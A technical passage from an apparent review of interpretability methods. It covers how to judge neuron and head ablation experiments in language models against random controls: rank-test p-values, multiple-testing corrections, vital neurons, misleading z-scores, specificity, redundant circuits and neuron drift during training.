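If the selected set is no different from a random one, it and the $N$ control sets are $N+1$ draws from the same distribution. Each is equally likely to do the most damage, so the selected set comes out on top with probability $1/(N+1)$. That is 17% with 5 controls and 4.8% with 20. More generally, if $b$ of the $N$ control sets do at least as much damage as the selected set, the probability that a random set would rank this high is

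$$p = \frac{b+1}{N+1}$$

This rank test uses only the order of the losses, so the shape of their distribution doesn't matter. Ties count towards $b$. On a 20-question test, for instance, every loss is a multiple of five percentage points, so several sets may tie.

The share of controls that do as much damage as the tested set, $b/N$, is only an estimate of the probability that a random control would do so. Treating it as exact produces too many false positives, as Phipson and Smyth explain in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (2010). With 20 controls and a threshold of 5%, a set would pass if at most one control did as much damage, which happens by chance 9.5% of the time. If no control did, $b/N$ would be zero, which would wrongly imply that chance could never produce the result.

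*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula that adds one to the numerator and denominator is exact for permutation tests if the random draws are all distinct and none repeats the original. A small $p$ in an ablation experiment means little if the controls are badly matched.

### Testing several functions

The more functions a researcher tests, the more likely it is that at least one selected set beats all its controls by chance. If there is no real effect for any of 16 functions, and each selected set is compared with its own $N$ controls, this happens with probability $1-\left(\frac{N}{N+1}\right)^{16}$.

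| Controls per function | Smallest possible $p$ | Chance that at least one of 16 beats all its controls |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 99% |
| 5 | 17% | 95% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 54% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 15% |
| 320 | 0.3% | 5% |

The last column assumes that the results are independent. At the other extreme, if all functions shared the same 20 control sets and each set damaged every function equally, the chance would be 16/36, or 44%.

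Holm's method corrects for the number of tests by comparing the smallest of 16 $p$-values with 0.05/16, the next with 0.05/15, and so on until one fails. For any function to pass, the smallest must be at most 1/320, which requires at least 319 controls. With 20 controls, no function could pass, even if silencing its selected set disabled the model completely and silencing the controls had no effect.

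Using $b/N$ as the $p$-value would make the correction for multiple testing ineffective. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes, each tested with 1,000 random permutations. Even if no gene has a real effect, about 30 will have $b = 0$, and a $p$-value of zero remains significant after any correction.

In their speech experiment, Zhao and colleagues compared each of 24 selected sets with 20 layer-matched random sets. By chance, about one of the 24 would do better than all its controls. Seven did, so chance is unlikely to explain all of them, but it could easily explain one.

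### Vital neurons and long tails

A selected set can also be exceptional for a reason unrelated to the function. Suppose that one neuron is vital to the whole model and each set contains 1% of all neurons. A control set misses this neuron with probability 0.99, so 20 control sets all miss it with probability $0.99^{20}$, or 82%. The control range then looks narrow, and ablating a selected set that contains the neuron does far more damage than ablating any control set. Ablating the same selected set would also do far more damage than the controls to almost any other function. A researcher would need 299 control sets for a 95% chance of including the neuron at least once.

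Some models have a few parameters that are vital. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed a few individual parameters in the matrix that turns neuron activations into an update to the residual stream. Perplexity rose from 9.6 to 42,024 in OLMo-7B, and by a factor of 3,663 in OLMo-1B. Silencing the neuron that feeds such a parameter removes the same contribution, so a few neurons are probably vital too. Large parameters aren't always vital, though. In five other models, zeroing parameters chosen for their size had no measurable effect.

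Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for the smallest set of units that raises perplexity at least tenfold when silenced. They added noise to the input, ranked units by how much their activations changed, and silenced them from the top down. In 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, between 3 and 45 units were enough. Silencing three units in Gemma-7B raised perplexity from 10 to more than $10^{21}$. Most of these units are coordinates of the update that a layer's feed-forward part adds to the residual stream, rather than neurons in the strict sense.

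The units are also vital only as a group, at least in the two models where Qin and colleagues tested every combination. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has four of these units, and its perplexity is 17.9 when none are silenced. Silencing any one raises it to at most 18.5, and any three to at most 24.9, but silencing all four raises it to 1.6 million. A random 1% of units contains all four only about once in 100 million draws, so no practical number of random controls would reveal the group. A ranking could still select all four, for example if it ranks units with unusual activations highly.

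The result also depends on how the controls are drawn. The language-network study drew them only from units outside the selected set, so if that set contains a vital neuron, no control can contain it. With 999 controls, ablating a random set should have a larger effect than ablating any of the controls 0.1% of the time. In the example above, this happens about 1% of the time if the controls exclude the set's members, because the set contains the vital neuron that often. Drawing controls from all units, including the selected ones, avoids this problem.

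### Why z-scores from a few controls mislead

Many studies report a z-score, which is the selected set's damage minus the controls' mean, divided by the controls' standard deviation. The z-score is a poor measure when a few sets do far more damage than the rest. Suppose ablating an ordinary set lowers the score by 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and ablating any set that contains the vital neuron lowers it by 60. If the selected set contains that neuron, its z-score depends mainly on how many of the 20 controls also contain it.

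| Controls with the vital neuron | Probability | Control mean | Standard deviation | z-score | Rank test $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 2.0 | 0.5 | 116 | 4.8% |
| 1 | 17% | 4.9 | 13 | 4.2 | 9.5% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 7.8 | 18 | 2.9 | 14% |

One random set in a hundred does the same damage as the set with a z-score of 116, so the score does not rule out chance. Using more controls would not solve this. With an unlimited number, the z-score would settle at 9.9. In a bell-shaped distribution that would mean a probability of less than one in a billion, but the true probability would still be 1%.

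In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) grouped attention heads that tend to focus on the same inputs, ablated one group at a time, and compared the rise in loss with that from ablating five random sets of heads. In all three tests, ablating the selected heads raised the loss more than ablating any of the five random sets.

| Model and input | Rise in loss, selected heads | Rise in loss, random heads (mean ± standard deviation) | z-score |
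|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, natural text | 1.44 | −0.12 ± 0.04 | 36 |
| Pythia 1B, natural text | 0.05 | −0.24 ± 0.15 | 1.95 |
| OLMo 1B, synthetic sequences | 1.85 | 0.60 ± 0.69 | 1.83 |

The rank test gives 17% for all three. The z-scores differ by a factor of 20, and the largest rise in loss has the smallest z-score. As Xu points out, the z-score of 36 is large mainly because the five controls vary so little. Five draws are too few to show whether random sets vary this little or these five missed a long tail.

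The OLMo result on natural text is probably still real, because it is about 1.5 nats from the nearest control and accuracy drops from 28% to 10%. However, the selected heads are all in the first two layers, while the controls apparently come from the whole model.

Even without a long tail, five controls give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the losses follow a bell curve, a random set reaches a z-score of 1.95 against five controls about 7.5% of the time, rather than the 2.6% given in a standard normal table. Xu's criteria also allow one of the five controls to match the selected heads on loss, and a random set would meet that criterion a third of the time.

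### Sixteen Python elements against hundreds of random sets

The earlier results for 16 Python elements, whose neurons came from a ranking calibrated by token position, used 20 random sets. Wilam repeated the experiment with 200 random sets to estimate the average effect, and compared each element separately with 320 random sets.

| Training data seen by the model | Median excess rise in loss, in nats (95% interval) | Elements above the random mean | Sign test $p$ | Elements that beat all 320 sets |
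|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion tokens | 0.06 (0.02–0.14) | 12 of 16 | 0.038 | 2 of 16 |
| 84 billion tokens | 0.25 (0.03–0.66) | 14 of 16 | 0.002 | 8 of 16 |
| 2,034 billion tokens | 0.40 (0.10–0.70) | 14 of 16 | 0.002 | 8 of 16 |

The sign test gives the probability that at least this many elements would exceed the random mean if each had an even chance of doing so. With 20 random sets, the number of elements above the mean at the first checkpoint rose from 12 to 13, which would have given a $p$ of 0.011. One element near the boundary therefore changes $p$ by a factor of more than three.

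Eight of the 16 elements have larger effects than all 320 random sets. They also pass a Holm correction at 0.05, but only just, since 16 × 1/321 is 0.0498. By chance, at least one of the 16 would do so in about one experiment in 20, so eight is strong evidence that these selected sets differ from random ones. However, the random sets match them only in size, so some of the difference could come from layer or activity. Individual effects can also be far larger than the median. For example, silencing the neurons for `try` raises the loss by 5.95 nats more than silencing a random set does.

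Wilam decided against expressing the damage in standard deviations of the random sets because, at the two later checkpoints, the standard deviation kept growing as Wilam drew more sets. A few of the random sets at these checkpoints included neurons that the model depends on heavily. The selected sets contain 5% of all neurons, so any one of these neurons would appear in about ten of 200 random sets, whereas 20 random sets would all miss it 36% of the time.

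Comparing with the mean introduces a separate bias, which makes the sign test too strict. A few very damaging random sets pull the mean above the effect of most random sets, so a random set exceeds it less than half the time. The more serious problem is that the 16 results are not independent. Many of the neurons for `for` also belong to other elements' sets. If several selected sets share a few important neurons, they will tend to exceed the random mean together, and the sign test will overstate the evidence.

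### A withdrawn finding in a fly larva

A narrow control range can easily make ordinary sets look special, as a study of a fruit-fly larva's brain shows. In *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome*, Therianos (2026) simulated 2,825 of the larva's neurons as a fixed network in which each neuron can reach all the others through some chain of connections. The controls were 1,000 rewired networks in which every neuron kept its number of connections and the total strength of its outgoing connections.

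The lateral horn, which processes smell, seemed to have an unusually small share in the network's dominant patterns of activity. For the single most dominant pattern, its share was 18.8 standard deviations from the average of the rewired networks. Therianos then made the same calculation for 1,000 arbitrary sets of 201 neurons, the size of the lateral horn, and 5% of them deviated by more than 42 standard deviations. The lateral horn lay just outside the 95th percentile on only one of five versions of the measure. On that version, 36% of the arbitrary sets also counted as extreme, and Therianos withdrew the finding.

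The rewired networks vary so little that many sets in the real brain lie far outside their range. This comparison can show that the real wiring is not random, but it cannot single out the lateral horn. Comparing a selected set in a language model with other sets in the same model avoids this error.

Therianos withdrew another claim that had rested on a narrow margin. The wiring of the region where smell signals enter the fly's learning centre appeared to spread those signals over more dimensions than any of 30 rewired versions, with a ratio of 1.535 against their maximum of 1.522. But 1.535 was the highest of three runs with different random seeds, and the other two gave 1.318 and 1.406, well inside the range of the rewired versions. If all 33 values had been drawn from the same distribution, the highest would have come from one of the three runs 9% of the time, compared with 3% for a single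 run.

### Less damage than any control

By chance, a selected set is as likely to do less damage than all $N$ controls as it is to do more, with probability $1/(N+1)$ in each case. A researcher who would report either unusually high or unusually low damage therefore has to double the $p$-value. With 20 controls, the smallest possible value is then 9.5%, and reaching 5% takes 39 controls.

A set can do less damage than the average control without being at this lower edge. In the invented example above, 20 controls have a mean loss of 4.9 points if one of them contains the vital neuron. A selected set with a loss of 4 points then has a negative excess, although it does twice the damage of an ordinary set and more damage than 19 of the 20 controls. The median control, at about 2 points, would be a better baseline here.

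Silencing heads can even improve performance, as Xu found in OLMoE, a model that sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks. Silencing a group of 22 attention heads lowered the loss by 0.65 on the kind of text Xu had used to identify them, compared with 0.08 for random heads. On other text it lowered the loss by 1.25, compared with 0.20. These effects lie 5.6 and 12.9 standard deviations from the controls, so the group would clearly pass a test that ignored their direction. Xu instead concludes that these heads mostly add noise to the predictions. They have an unusually large influence, but the experiment gives no evidence that they are necessary.

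The direction of an effect can depend on how the researcher measures performance. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), ablating some neurons improved the average logit difference, a measure of how strongly the model prefers the correct answer, but lowered accuracy. The suggested explanation is that ablation greatly strengthens the correct answer on only a few prompts. Suppose the logit difference is 1 on each of ten prompts. If ablation raises it to 21 on two prompts and lowers it to −0.5 on the other eight, the average rises to 3.8 while accuracy falls from 100% to 20%. The same set of neurons could then lie at opposite edges of the control range on the two measures.

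### Floors and ceilings

Damage also has an upper limit, because a model that has lost an ability can usually still guess. If the intact model scores 85% on a test where guessing gives 50%, ablating a set can be expected to lower the score by at most about 35 points. A selected set that lowers it by 34 points would fall within a control range of 30 to 35, even if a test with a larger gap between the intact score and chance would have separated that set from the controls.

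Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows how this happens as the ablated share grows. Jiang trained small models to track how deeply brackets are nested, then removed directions from one 128-dimensional layer of each model. These were either the directions from which a probe could decode the depth or an equal number of random ones. The table gives the average share of above-chance accuracy that the models lost.

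| Model | 32 probe directions | 32 random directions | 100 probe directions | 100 random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 83% | 4% | 93% | 59% |
| Mamba-2 | 67% | 1% | 85% | 35% |
| LSTM | 57% | 28% | 86% | 63% |

Removing 100 probe directions does more damage than removing fewer, but in the transformer the difference in damage between probe and random directions shrinks from 79 to 35 percentage points. The comparison is most informative when enough directions are removed to harm the function, but too few for random removal to harm it.

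A performance loss close to zero is also hard to interpret. On two other tasks, removing a single probe direction reduced the models' performance by less than 5%. A new probe could still decode the relevant information almost perfectly, because other directions contained it too. Removing many probe directions reduced performance by between 78% and 98% in nine of ten cases, compared with at most 4% for random directions. If removing a selected set does no more damage than removing its controls, copies of the information may therefore remain elsewhere.

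Some scores are too coarse to register the damage. When Subramanian and colleagues raised OLMo-7B's perplexity more than four-thousandfold, its accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell from 73% to 61%. In Xu's test of Pythia on natural text, the loss rose by only 0.05, but the logit of the correct token fell by 3, which put it 52 standard deviations below the controls. Five controls give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, but the difference between the two measures still shows that an effect can be at the edge of the control range on one score and far outside it on another.

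A ceiling on the measured score can also limit the z-score. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, tested how well the activation of a single unit inside an attention head reveals that a model is copying a domain name or IP address from its prompt. The score is 1 for perfect detection and 0.5 for guessing. In Qwen3.5-4B, the unit whose ablation did the most harm scored 1.000, while 20 random units averaged 0.667 with a standard deviation of 0.186. The resulting z-score is only 1.8, but that is the highest any unit could have reached against these controls. In Qwen3-8B, the chosen unit scored 0.665, below the average random unit, so it is no better a detector than an arbitrary one.

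### Effects that are small but real

A result at the edge of the control range may reflect a real but small effect. If a function depends only slightly more on the selected units than on others, ablating the selected set would do somewhat more damage than ablating most random sets. If it does more damage than 97% of all possible control sets, it will beat all of 20 controls 54% of the time, so whether the function looks localised depends largely on which controls are drawn. With 1,000 controls, about 30 would do at least as much damage, $p$ would be close to 3%, and another 1,000 draws would give nearly the same result. Researchers should fix the number of controls in advance, because stopping as soon as the selected set is ahead makes a false positive more likely.

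A lead over the best control may also depend on which questions were in the test. On a test of 50 questions, each answer is worth two percentage points, so a two-point lead may reflect a single answer. Testing the selected set and all the controls again on new questions should shrink or remove a lead that came from the choice of questions, but leave a real one about the same size. This retest can't rule out the effect of a vital neuron, because ablating it would lower accuracy on the new questions as much as on the old ones.

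Combining many functions can reveal an effect that is too small to detect in any one of them. Suppose a study tests 16 functions, and the selected set for each does more damage than 16 of its 20 controls. The $p$-value for each function is 5/21, or 24%, so none would be significant alone. But if the functions are independent and the selected sets are no different from random ones, the chance that all 16 do at least this well is about one in ten billion. This would be strong evidence that the ranking tends to find units that matter more than random ones, but it would not identify which functions are localised.

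Results can also be combined across models. The language-network study drew only three random sets per model, so the smallest possible $p$ for any one model is 25%. If the language units did more damage than all three sets in each of the ten models, the combined probability of this happening by chance would be about one in a million. Results from different models are likely to be more independent than results for several functions in one model, where a single vital neuron could appear in many of the selected sets.

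## Whether the damage is specific and the selected set unique

Even if ablating the selected set does more damage than ablating any matched random set, the selected set may serve many functions, and another set with no units in common may matter just as much. "Localised" can therefore mean that the set matters more than matched random sets, that it is specific to one function, or that no other set matters as much.

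| Claim | Meaning | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The function depends on this set more than on ordinary units | Matched random sets |
| Specificity | The set matters more for this function than for others | Other tasks, sets selected for other tasks, or activations taken from inputs with different content |
| Uniqueness | No other set of this size would do | Sets that share no units with this one |

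"Necessary" has a looser meaning here than in ordinary language. Researchers call a set necessary if silencing it lowers accuracy from, say, 85% to 70% and silencing random sets barely lowers it, even though the model can still do most of the task without the set.

### Specificity across tasks

The selective effect defined earlier compares one set's damage on two tests, which can mislead if one test is fragile. A researcher can instead compare two sets on one test. If $S_f$ is the set selected for function $f$ and $S_g$ the set selected for $g$, the difference is

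$$D(S_f, f) - D(S_g, f)$$

This avoids the problem of fragile tests but can mislead if $S_f$ harms everything, perhaps only because it is larger.

Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, encountered the problem of size in Mamba-2, a language model without attention that processes text token by token and carries a compressed state forward. Each of its units, called heads, has a gate that controls how strongly the current token changes that state. Jiang and Zhang selected heads whose gates respond to the token marking the start of a text and to no other kind of boundary, as well as "dual" heads, which respond to exactly two kinds, such as the start of a text and a line break. They then set the factor that scales the heads' output to a constant value of one and measured the loss on the first eight tokens of Wikipedia texts.

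| Model size | Start-of-text heads | Dual heads | Rise in loss, start-of-text | Rise in loss, dual | Ratio | Ratio per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 251 | 826 | 2.13 | 10.33 | 4.8 | 1.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 254 | 1,810 | 2.66 | 17.07 | 6.4 | 0.9 |

The dual heads seem about five times as important, but there are three to seven times as many of them. In a further experiment, Jiang and Zhang set the heads' output to zero and compared each set with 30 random sets of the same size. In the smaller model, zeroing the dual heads did 0.40 nats less damage than zeroing random heads, while zeroing the start-of-text heads did 1.12 nats more.

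The start-of-text heads aren't specific to the start of a text. Silencing them in the larger model also cut its retrieval of a fact hidden in a 1,024-token passage from 30 successes in 30 trials to none. Silencing equally active heads of other kinds left retrieval intact.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared the sets of units selected for six tasks, from addition to school science questions, in five models of up to four billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they ranked units by a gradient score and took the top 10%. They then kept the units that were in the top 10% for at least half of the examples. They did this once for whole components (attention heads and entire feed-forward blocks) and once for single neurons. The rows below give averages over models and tasks, except the last, which gives a median.

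| Measure | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Excess damage over random units, as a share of intact accuracy | 56% | 49% |
| Excess damage over the other tasks' sets, in points | 0.7 | 29.4 |
| The same with mean ablation, in points | 1.6 | 36.1 |
| Share of one example's top units that belong to the task's set | 88.6% | 3.9% |

Silencing a task's selected components does clearly more damage than silencing random units, so with only a random control, six tasks would have appeared localised. But silencing another task's components does almost as much damage. The sets for different tasks largely consist of the same feed-forward blocks, each of which contains thousands of neurons.

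The 29-point gap for neurons is good evidence of specificity. If damage depended only on how fragile task $A$ is and how harmful set $B$ is in general, then $D(S_B, A) = t_A + s_B$. The gap for task $A$ would be $s_A$ minus the average $s_B$ of the other sets. These gaps would average exactly zero over all tasks, even if the gap for one task were large.

The neurons are still only relatively specific. In Gemma-2-2B, silencing the neurons for addition removed all accuracy on addition, while silencing another task's neurons removed 26% to 31% of the accuracy on addition and three other tasks. Han and colleagues found a much clearer separation between broad domains. Silencing their language neurons lowered performance on other language tasks by 20.4%, but on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. The units in the language-network study seem far less specific, perhaps partly because its ranking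 does not account for their effect on the output.

The last row of the table shows that most neurons that rank highly for one example of a task recur in fewer than half of the others. On the task of naming the person who receives something, silencing the recurring neurons left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani repeated this test in Gemma-2-2B with sparse autoencoder features. Silencing the 256 recurring features did no harm, but silencing each example's own top features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. Some of this difference arises because the sets chosen for each example were several times larger. Li and Subramani suggest that the recurring features encode the wording of the prompt, while the features that determine the name vary between examples. Any ranking that averages over prompts may therefore miss components that matter only for particular prompts.

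### Inputs with different content

A set of neurons can be necessary for a task and still carry no information about the particular question. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tests for this by resampling, a form of activation patching that takes the replacement values from other questions. If a neuron carries information specific to the question, replacing its value should disturb the answer.

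The test uses the small model Qwen3-0.6B and ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. For each question, the selected set is the 12 neurons that do the most damage when zeroed. Zeroing them lowers the margin (the logit of the correct option minus that of the other) by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons in the same layers has almost no effect. The effect carries over to rephrased questions, and a set chosen on these ten questions lowers the margin on ten new ones by 24%. This is a convincing result by the usual standards.

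Yet resampling the neurons' activations from the other capital questions changes the margin by at most 1%. The activations are nearly the same for every question, with a typical magnitude of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12, so zeroing moves them about 20 times as far as resampling. The answer depends on this nearly constant signal, but there is no evidence that it contains information about Paris or Stockholm.

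The neurons may still be useful for geography. Like other forms of activation patching, resampling reveals only what differs between the inputs, and all of these questions ask about capitals in the same format. Resampling would give this result both for a neuron used for capital questions in general and for one that helps the model choose between two options. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to resample from questions on other subjects in the same format. Researchers who use content-matched inputs therefore need to decide at what level the selected set should be specific.

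A second experiment in the same study has more specific sets. It follows a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons from a larger model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". The experiment gives three small models two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the film's main character. It then replaces the activations of 12 neurons with those from a run on the first step alone ("Who is the main character?"). This usually makes the model prefer the intermediate answer, in this case Simba, while doing the same with random neurons never does.

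Intervening on the same neurons shifts the margin by only 9% to 18% of its size on other two-step questions, compared with 150% to 190% on their own question. But copying activations from an unrelated two-step question into these neurons also removes 85% to 92% of the margin. Much of the effect therefore comes from disrupting the right answer, which doesn't require any information about Simba.

### Other sets with the same effect

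*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tests all 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons for every two-step question. It counts how often two subsets that share no neurons each flip the answer.

| Model | Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | Smallest subset that flips the answer | Flipped questions with disjoint flipping subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
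| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

Disjoint subsets are common when the model's preference was narrow before ablation. They exist for 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. This is only suggestive, because the cut-off of 4 was chosen after looking at the data, but it makes sense, since a small change can reverse a narrow preference.

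Narrow margins can't explain every case in which two disjoint subsets each flip the answer. If the neurons' effects added up, this would require all 12 neurons together to shift the margin by more than twice its size. The median shift is 1.9 times the margin in Llama and 1.8 times in Gemma, so at most five questions per model can meet this condition, yet seven in each model have disjoint subsets. In some cases, then, different neurons partly duplicate each other's function. The search covered only the 12 selected neurons, so there may be more alternatives elsewhere in the model.

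Copying activations shows which sets are enough to change an answer. Silencing gives different evidence, which is easy to misread. Suppose two disjoint sets, A and B, both contribute to a function worth 30 points.

| Arrangement | Loss, A silenced | Loss, B silenced | Loss, both silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| The function needs both A and B | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Either A or B is enough | 0 | 0 | 30 |

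If silencing set A does great damage and silencing set B does too, neither can replace the other. They may be consecutive steps of one computation. The result refutes the claim that only A matters, but it is also evidence against redundancy. If the sets were redundant, silencing either one alone would do little damage, and silencing both would do a lot.

This distinction affects how to interpret Jiang and Zhang's main result. They selected another set of Mamba-2 heads, the same size as the start-of-text set, by high activation alone. In the larger model, the two sets share only 13 of 254 heads. Silencing either set did more damage than silencing random sets. The shared heads could account for all of this extra damage, so Jiang and Zhang also silenced each set without them. The table gives the rise in loss beyond that from 30 random sets.

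| Model size and tokens tested | Start-of-text heads | High-activation heads | Start-of-text only | High-activation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, first tokens | 0.81 | 3.22 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3 billion, line breaks | 1.76 | 8.24 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7 billion, first tokens | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7 billion, line breaks | 6.79 | 7.34 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

At least one of the remainders still does more damage than random heads in every row, and both do in the last row only, so the shared heads don't account for all the damage. In the smaller model, the start-of-text heads without the shared ones do less damage than random heads, which suggests that the ranking picked out its important heads almost by accident. Jiang and Zhang are right that the selected set isn't the only one that matters, but the experiment gives little evidence of two interchangeable sets. The ranking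 also reveals little about how the heads work. Altering the gate signal used for the ranking changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while silencing the heads' output changed it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats.

Different rankings can also select different sets for the same task in ordinary transformers. When Li and Subramani replaced their gradient score with a form of relevance propagation, the two neuron sets for a task had an average overlap of 0.16. Yet the sets were about equally necessary for the task and nearly equally specific to it. Li and Subramani didn't silence the shared neurons on their own, so those neurons may account for most of the damage from silencing either set.

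The same question applies to the neurons that *H-Neurons* linked to false answers. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the selection in Gemma 3 4B on three collections of questions and applied five checks. The selection trains a classifier with a penalty that sets most neurons' weights to zero. It tends to keep an arbitrary neuron when several have similar activations. For each collection, it kept between 4 and 10 of the model's 348,160 neurons.

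- Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron outside the set.
- When Cavus and colleagues resampled the training data, the selected sets had an average overlap of 0.45 to 0.69.
- With a penalty that spreads weight over similar neurons, at most a quarter of the selected neurons still ranked at the top.
- Silencing the neurons for general trivia lowered accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, compared with 48.2% for random neurons in the same layers.
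- No neuron appeared in the sets for all three collections, although the trivia and biomedical sets shared four.

Cavus and colleagues conclude that their findings "refine rather than refute" the original claim. The neurons help to detect false answers, and silencing them has an effect, but they aren't a unique location. The evidence is strong that the selection method doesn't pick out a unique set, but weaker that other neurons could play the same causal role. Two neurons with similar activations can have different output vectors, so one may not be able to replace the other. Cavus and colleagues propose testing this by silencing the correlated neurons, but didn't run the test. They also don't report how many random neurons have equally close partners.

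The causal evidence is weaker than the verdict suggests. Silencing random neurons lowers accuracy by 1.4 points, compared with 2.4 for the selected neurons, and the significance test compares the silenced model with the intact one, not with the random control. The drop is also odd, since silencing neurons that drive false answers should raise accuracy. The selected set may include neurons active for true answers, because the selection kept every neuron with a non-zero weight.

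### Neurons that change during training

A function can also depend on different neurons at different points in training. *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) followed the neurons selected for 169 Python elements in OpenCoder-1.5B over two trillion tokens of training. For the 16 elements in the ablation experiment, loss on the tokens that the grammar determines stopped falling within the first 4% of training, but the damage from silencing the neurons selected at the time kept growing. The selected neurons were still changing at the end of training for all 169 elements, by about twice as much as measurement noise would explain.

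By the end of training, only 14% of the neurons selected at 84 billion tokens were still in the current set. Silencing the old set in the final model raised the loss by 0.14 nats more than silencing random sets (95% interval −0.01 to 0.42). Silencing the current set raised it by 0.28 nats more than silencing the old one. The old neurons may therefore retain a little of the function, but the model mostly relies on the new ones.

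The turnover isn't completely random, since 57% of the neurons that left a set later returned to it, compared with 17% of similar neurons that had also been outside it. Wilam concludes that a lasting pool of neurons can carry each element and that the set is a changing sample from this pool. Of the five explanations Wilam considers, the best supported is that many sets implement the same function and training moves between them.

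Wilam ranks neurons by a contrast, so many of those that came and went may have contributed little to the output. In another study that Wilam cites, researchers chose neurons by their estimated effect, and a few dozen neurons for subject-verb agreement in the model Pythia largely persisted once training had narrowed the set down. Wilam's result concerns one training run and doesn't show that the old and new neurons are interchangeable at any one time. Still, it means that a localisation result for one version of a model may not hold after further training.

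### Whether redundancy refutes localisation

One reply is that a function can be localised in several places. People can live with one kidney, but kidneys still have a particular function. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* supports this reply with 75 circuits (sets of connections between components that together perform a task) from five Pythia models that had to copy a sequence of common or rare words. The circuits for common and rare words looked different, but each also worked for the other kind of word. In the four larger models, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. The method can detect real differences, since it found one in small models trained to follow two separate rules.

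Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, present the strongest case against a unique set. They searched GPT-2 for circuits that name the person who receives something, penalising the reuse of connections from earlier circuits. They found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that share only 96. Each solved every example with all other connections set to zero. However, an optimiser that can choose among more than 30,000 connections may assemble a working circuit that the intact model doesn't use in that form.

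The circuits found in repeated searches also shared a core of eleven connections, which was enough for over 90% accuracy. Chen and colleagues reduced this core to three connections that reached 87%. Removing any one of the three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. A researcher who removed them only one at a time would have concluded that none of them matters. Shilov and colleagues describe a similar pattern in their six neurons for "an" as "redundant voting", in which the neurons contribute unequally and can partly replace each other.

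The reply is therefore convincing as long as the alternatives are few and together make up a small part of the model. If five disjoint sets of 1% can each carry a function, the function is localised in 5% of the units. If almost any 1% can carry it, it isn't localised at all, and silencing the selected set should do no more damage than silencing random sets. Between these extremes, a researcher can silence the first set, rank the remaining units again, and continue until the function fails. Silencing random sets of the same total size would show whether it fails unusually early.

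"Localised" can then keep its earlier meaning of exceptional and selective damage, but only for one version of a model, one kind of unit, and the prompts and other functions tested. Not every unit in the set has to matter, and the set doesn't have to be the only one. No practical experiment can prove that a set is unique, because there are more than $10^{3000}$ ways to choose 1% of the 131,072 units in LLaMA-3-8B. If a search finds an alternative, the set is not unique; otherwise, a researcher can report only that this particular search found none.

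## Conflicting results on social reasoning and mathematics

Three studies from 2025 and 2026 reached conflicting conclusions about whether language models use separate units to reason about other people's minds and to do mathematics. In the human brain, these abilities depend largely on different networks. One network responds when people think about what others believe or want, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. Mathematics and logic engage the multiple demand network, which responds to many kinds of difficult task, and more strongly to harder ones. The original language-network study looked for counterparts of both networks in language models, with mixed results.

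In a follow-up, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues came to doubt that a contrast ranking finds the causal units. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues used many more stories in *On Emergent Social World Models* and found some support for social units. Han and colleagues ranked neurons by a gradient score and found largely separate neurons for language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning.

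| | Jamaa and colleagues | Tsvilodub and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 11 language and 5 vision-language models, 3 to 90 billion parameters | 20 language models, 7 to 72 billion | 6 language models, 24 to 123 billion |
| Kind of unit | Coordinates of each layer's output | Coordinates of each layer's output | Neurons |
| Contrast | 10 false-belief v 10 false-photograph stories; 100 hard v 100 easy sums | Eight localisers built from 1,400 generated stories | 204 to 2,664 pairs of prompts per task, with different correct answers |
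| Score | Welch's t, signed | Absolute value of Welch's t, significant units only | Activation difference × gradient, positive scores only |
| Read position | Average over tokens | Last token before the answer | Last token of the prompt |
| Share silenced | 1% | At most 1% | 0.1% |
| Replacement value | Zero | Zero | Activation on the alternative prompt |
| Tokens silenced | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
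| Controls | 15 random sets; bottom 1% of the ranking | Equally many units with the smallest absolute t | Neurons selected for other tasks; no random sets reported |
| Tests | Three sets of false-belief questions, one of mathematics, two with pictures | 19 to 24 social and pragmatic datasets per model, two of general language, none of mathematics | 46 tasks: 8 language, 20 formal, 9 physical, 9 social |
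| Scoring | The letter that the model generates | The most probable answer | Both prompts of a pair must be right |
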